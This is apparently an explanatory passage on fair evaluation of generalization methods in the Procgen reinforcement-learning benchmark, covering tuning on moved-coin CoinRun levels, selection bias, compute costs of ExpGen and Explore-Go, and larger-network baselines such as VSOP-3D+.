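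Tuning matters for goal misgeneralization because developers cannot tell from scores on ordinary CoinRun levels which settings lead an agent to pursue the coin. A developer may therefore try several settings and keep the one that scores best on levels where the coin has been moved. Choosing among 16 settings this way can supply up to four bits of information about the new levels, compared with one bit from the human choice in the ACE experiment. Rewards used for tuning should count when judging whether a method works without rewards from the new levels.

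Tuning a method separately for each game gives it another advantage. Zisselman and colleagues chose ExpGen's agreement threshold game by game. Suppose a team tries five equally good settings in a game, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the five will typically score about 0.035 above their true average. If the team reports the best score for each game, it will report gains that don't exist. Choosing the setting on separate validation levels and then testing once on new levels avoids this, provided the baseline gets the same search.

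Comparisons also need a rule for choosing which checkpoint to score. Agarwal and colleagues found that some Atari papers reported the highest score reached during training, while competing papers reported the final score. When they scored an older method by its maximum too, most of the apparent progress disappeared.

### Counting every step and every network

Based on the published settings, ExpGen appears to train ten reward-seeking agents and an exploration policy for 25 million steps each. That totals 275 million steps, 11 times as many as one PPO agent. According to Cobbe and colleagues, 25 million steps at the easy difficulty take about 3 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, a study with 16 games and ten training runs per game would take about 480 hours for PPO and 5,280 for ExpGen. ExpGen also has to run several networks at every step of play.

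Giving PPO more training steps makes the comparison fairer. Zisselman and colleagues doubled its training to 50 million steps, but its test score rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 in Maze and from 2.4 to 2.5 in Heist. They also trained IDAAC for 100 million steps in Maze and Jumper, and its test scores stopped improving at about 25 million. More training on the same 200 levels therefore does not explain ExpGen's gains in these games. A plain ensemble of ten agents or a larger single network would be a better use of the same training budget. ExpGen could also use less compute, since with four reward-seeking agents instead of ten it still scored 8.0 in Maze, compared with 8.2 for the full ensemble in the same test.

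In *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), a separate exploration agent starts each training episode and plays for a random number of steps, up to 200 in Procgen. A PPO agent then takes over from wherever the explorer stopped, so it practices from more varied starting points. The total step count includes the exploration steps, even though the PPO agent does not learn from them.

In a small grid world where each training task had its own background color, ordinary PPO tended to fail on new backgrounds, and Explore-Go did significantly better over 100 seeds. In Procgen, with five seeds per game, Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 of 16 games. It may have done better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect their exploration agent was not very good at reaching new situations. In the three games where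 the method may have helped, other objects move on their own, so the scene changes even if the player hardly explores.

### Larger networks as baselines

A plain method can also improve enough to overtake earlier specialized ones. Cobbe and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in PPO's network improved its scores on new levels, but many later papers kept the smallest of the three networks as their standard.

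Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, changed the network of VSOP, an actor-critic method that uses dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) to make the agent explore more where it is uncertain. They gave the network the last 16 frames instead of one, doubled the number of channels and used three-dimensional convolutions, which can detect patterns over time as well as within an image. They used the same settings for the resulting method, VSOP-3D+, in every game.

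The table compares their reported means with means calculated from the ExpGen team's results. Both teams trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps.

| Method | Mean normalized test score | Runs per game |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.31 | 10 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 0.42 | 10 |
| VSOP, original network | 0.42 | 5 |
| IDAAC | 0.50 | 10 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | 0.58 | 10 |
| VSOP-3D+ | 0.64 | 5 |

If the two teams normalized scores in the same way, the original VSOP matches the average of ExpGen built on PPO without an ensemble, and VSOP-3D+ exceeds even ExpGen built on IDAAC. The comparison is approximate because Jesson and Jiang lacked the resources to rerun the rival methods. VSOP-3D+'s higher average also doesn't mean it matches ExpGen in Maze and Heist. VSOP-3D+ improved on the original VSOP in most games, but not in Jumper or CaveFlyer, and it did worse in Plunder.

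Jesson and Jiang report that the optimality gap, the average distance from a perfect score, fell from 0.58 to 0.36, a 37.9% reduction. They also describe the improvement as a 52.5% increase in the mean. Both percentages refer to the same gain of about 0.22.

It is unclear which change to the network helped most. An intermediate version with 8 frames, three-dimensional convolutions and the original number of channels did better than VSOP but worse than VSOP-3D+. The last step added both frames and channels, and limits on memory and running time also forced changes to the training settings. PPO with 8 frames and three-dimensional convolutions did not improve as VSOP had, and it got worse in some games. The researchers suspect that PPO does not explore enough to collect the varied data that a larger network needs.

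These tests used Procgen's ordinary levels, so they don't show whether a larger network would pursue a misplaced coin. A team testing a remedy in CoinRun should still include a larger network as a baseline, because an agent that plays better will survive longer and run into more coins by accident.
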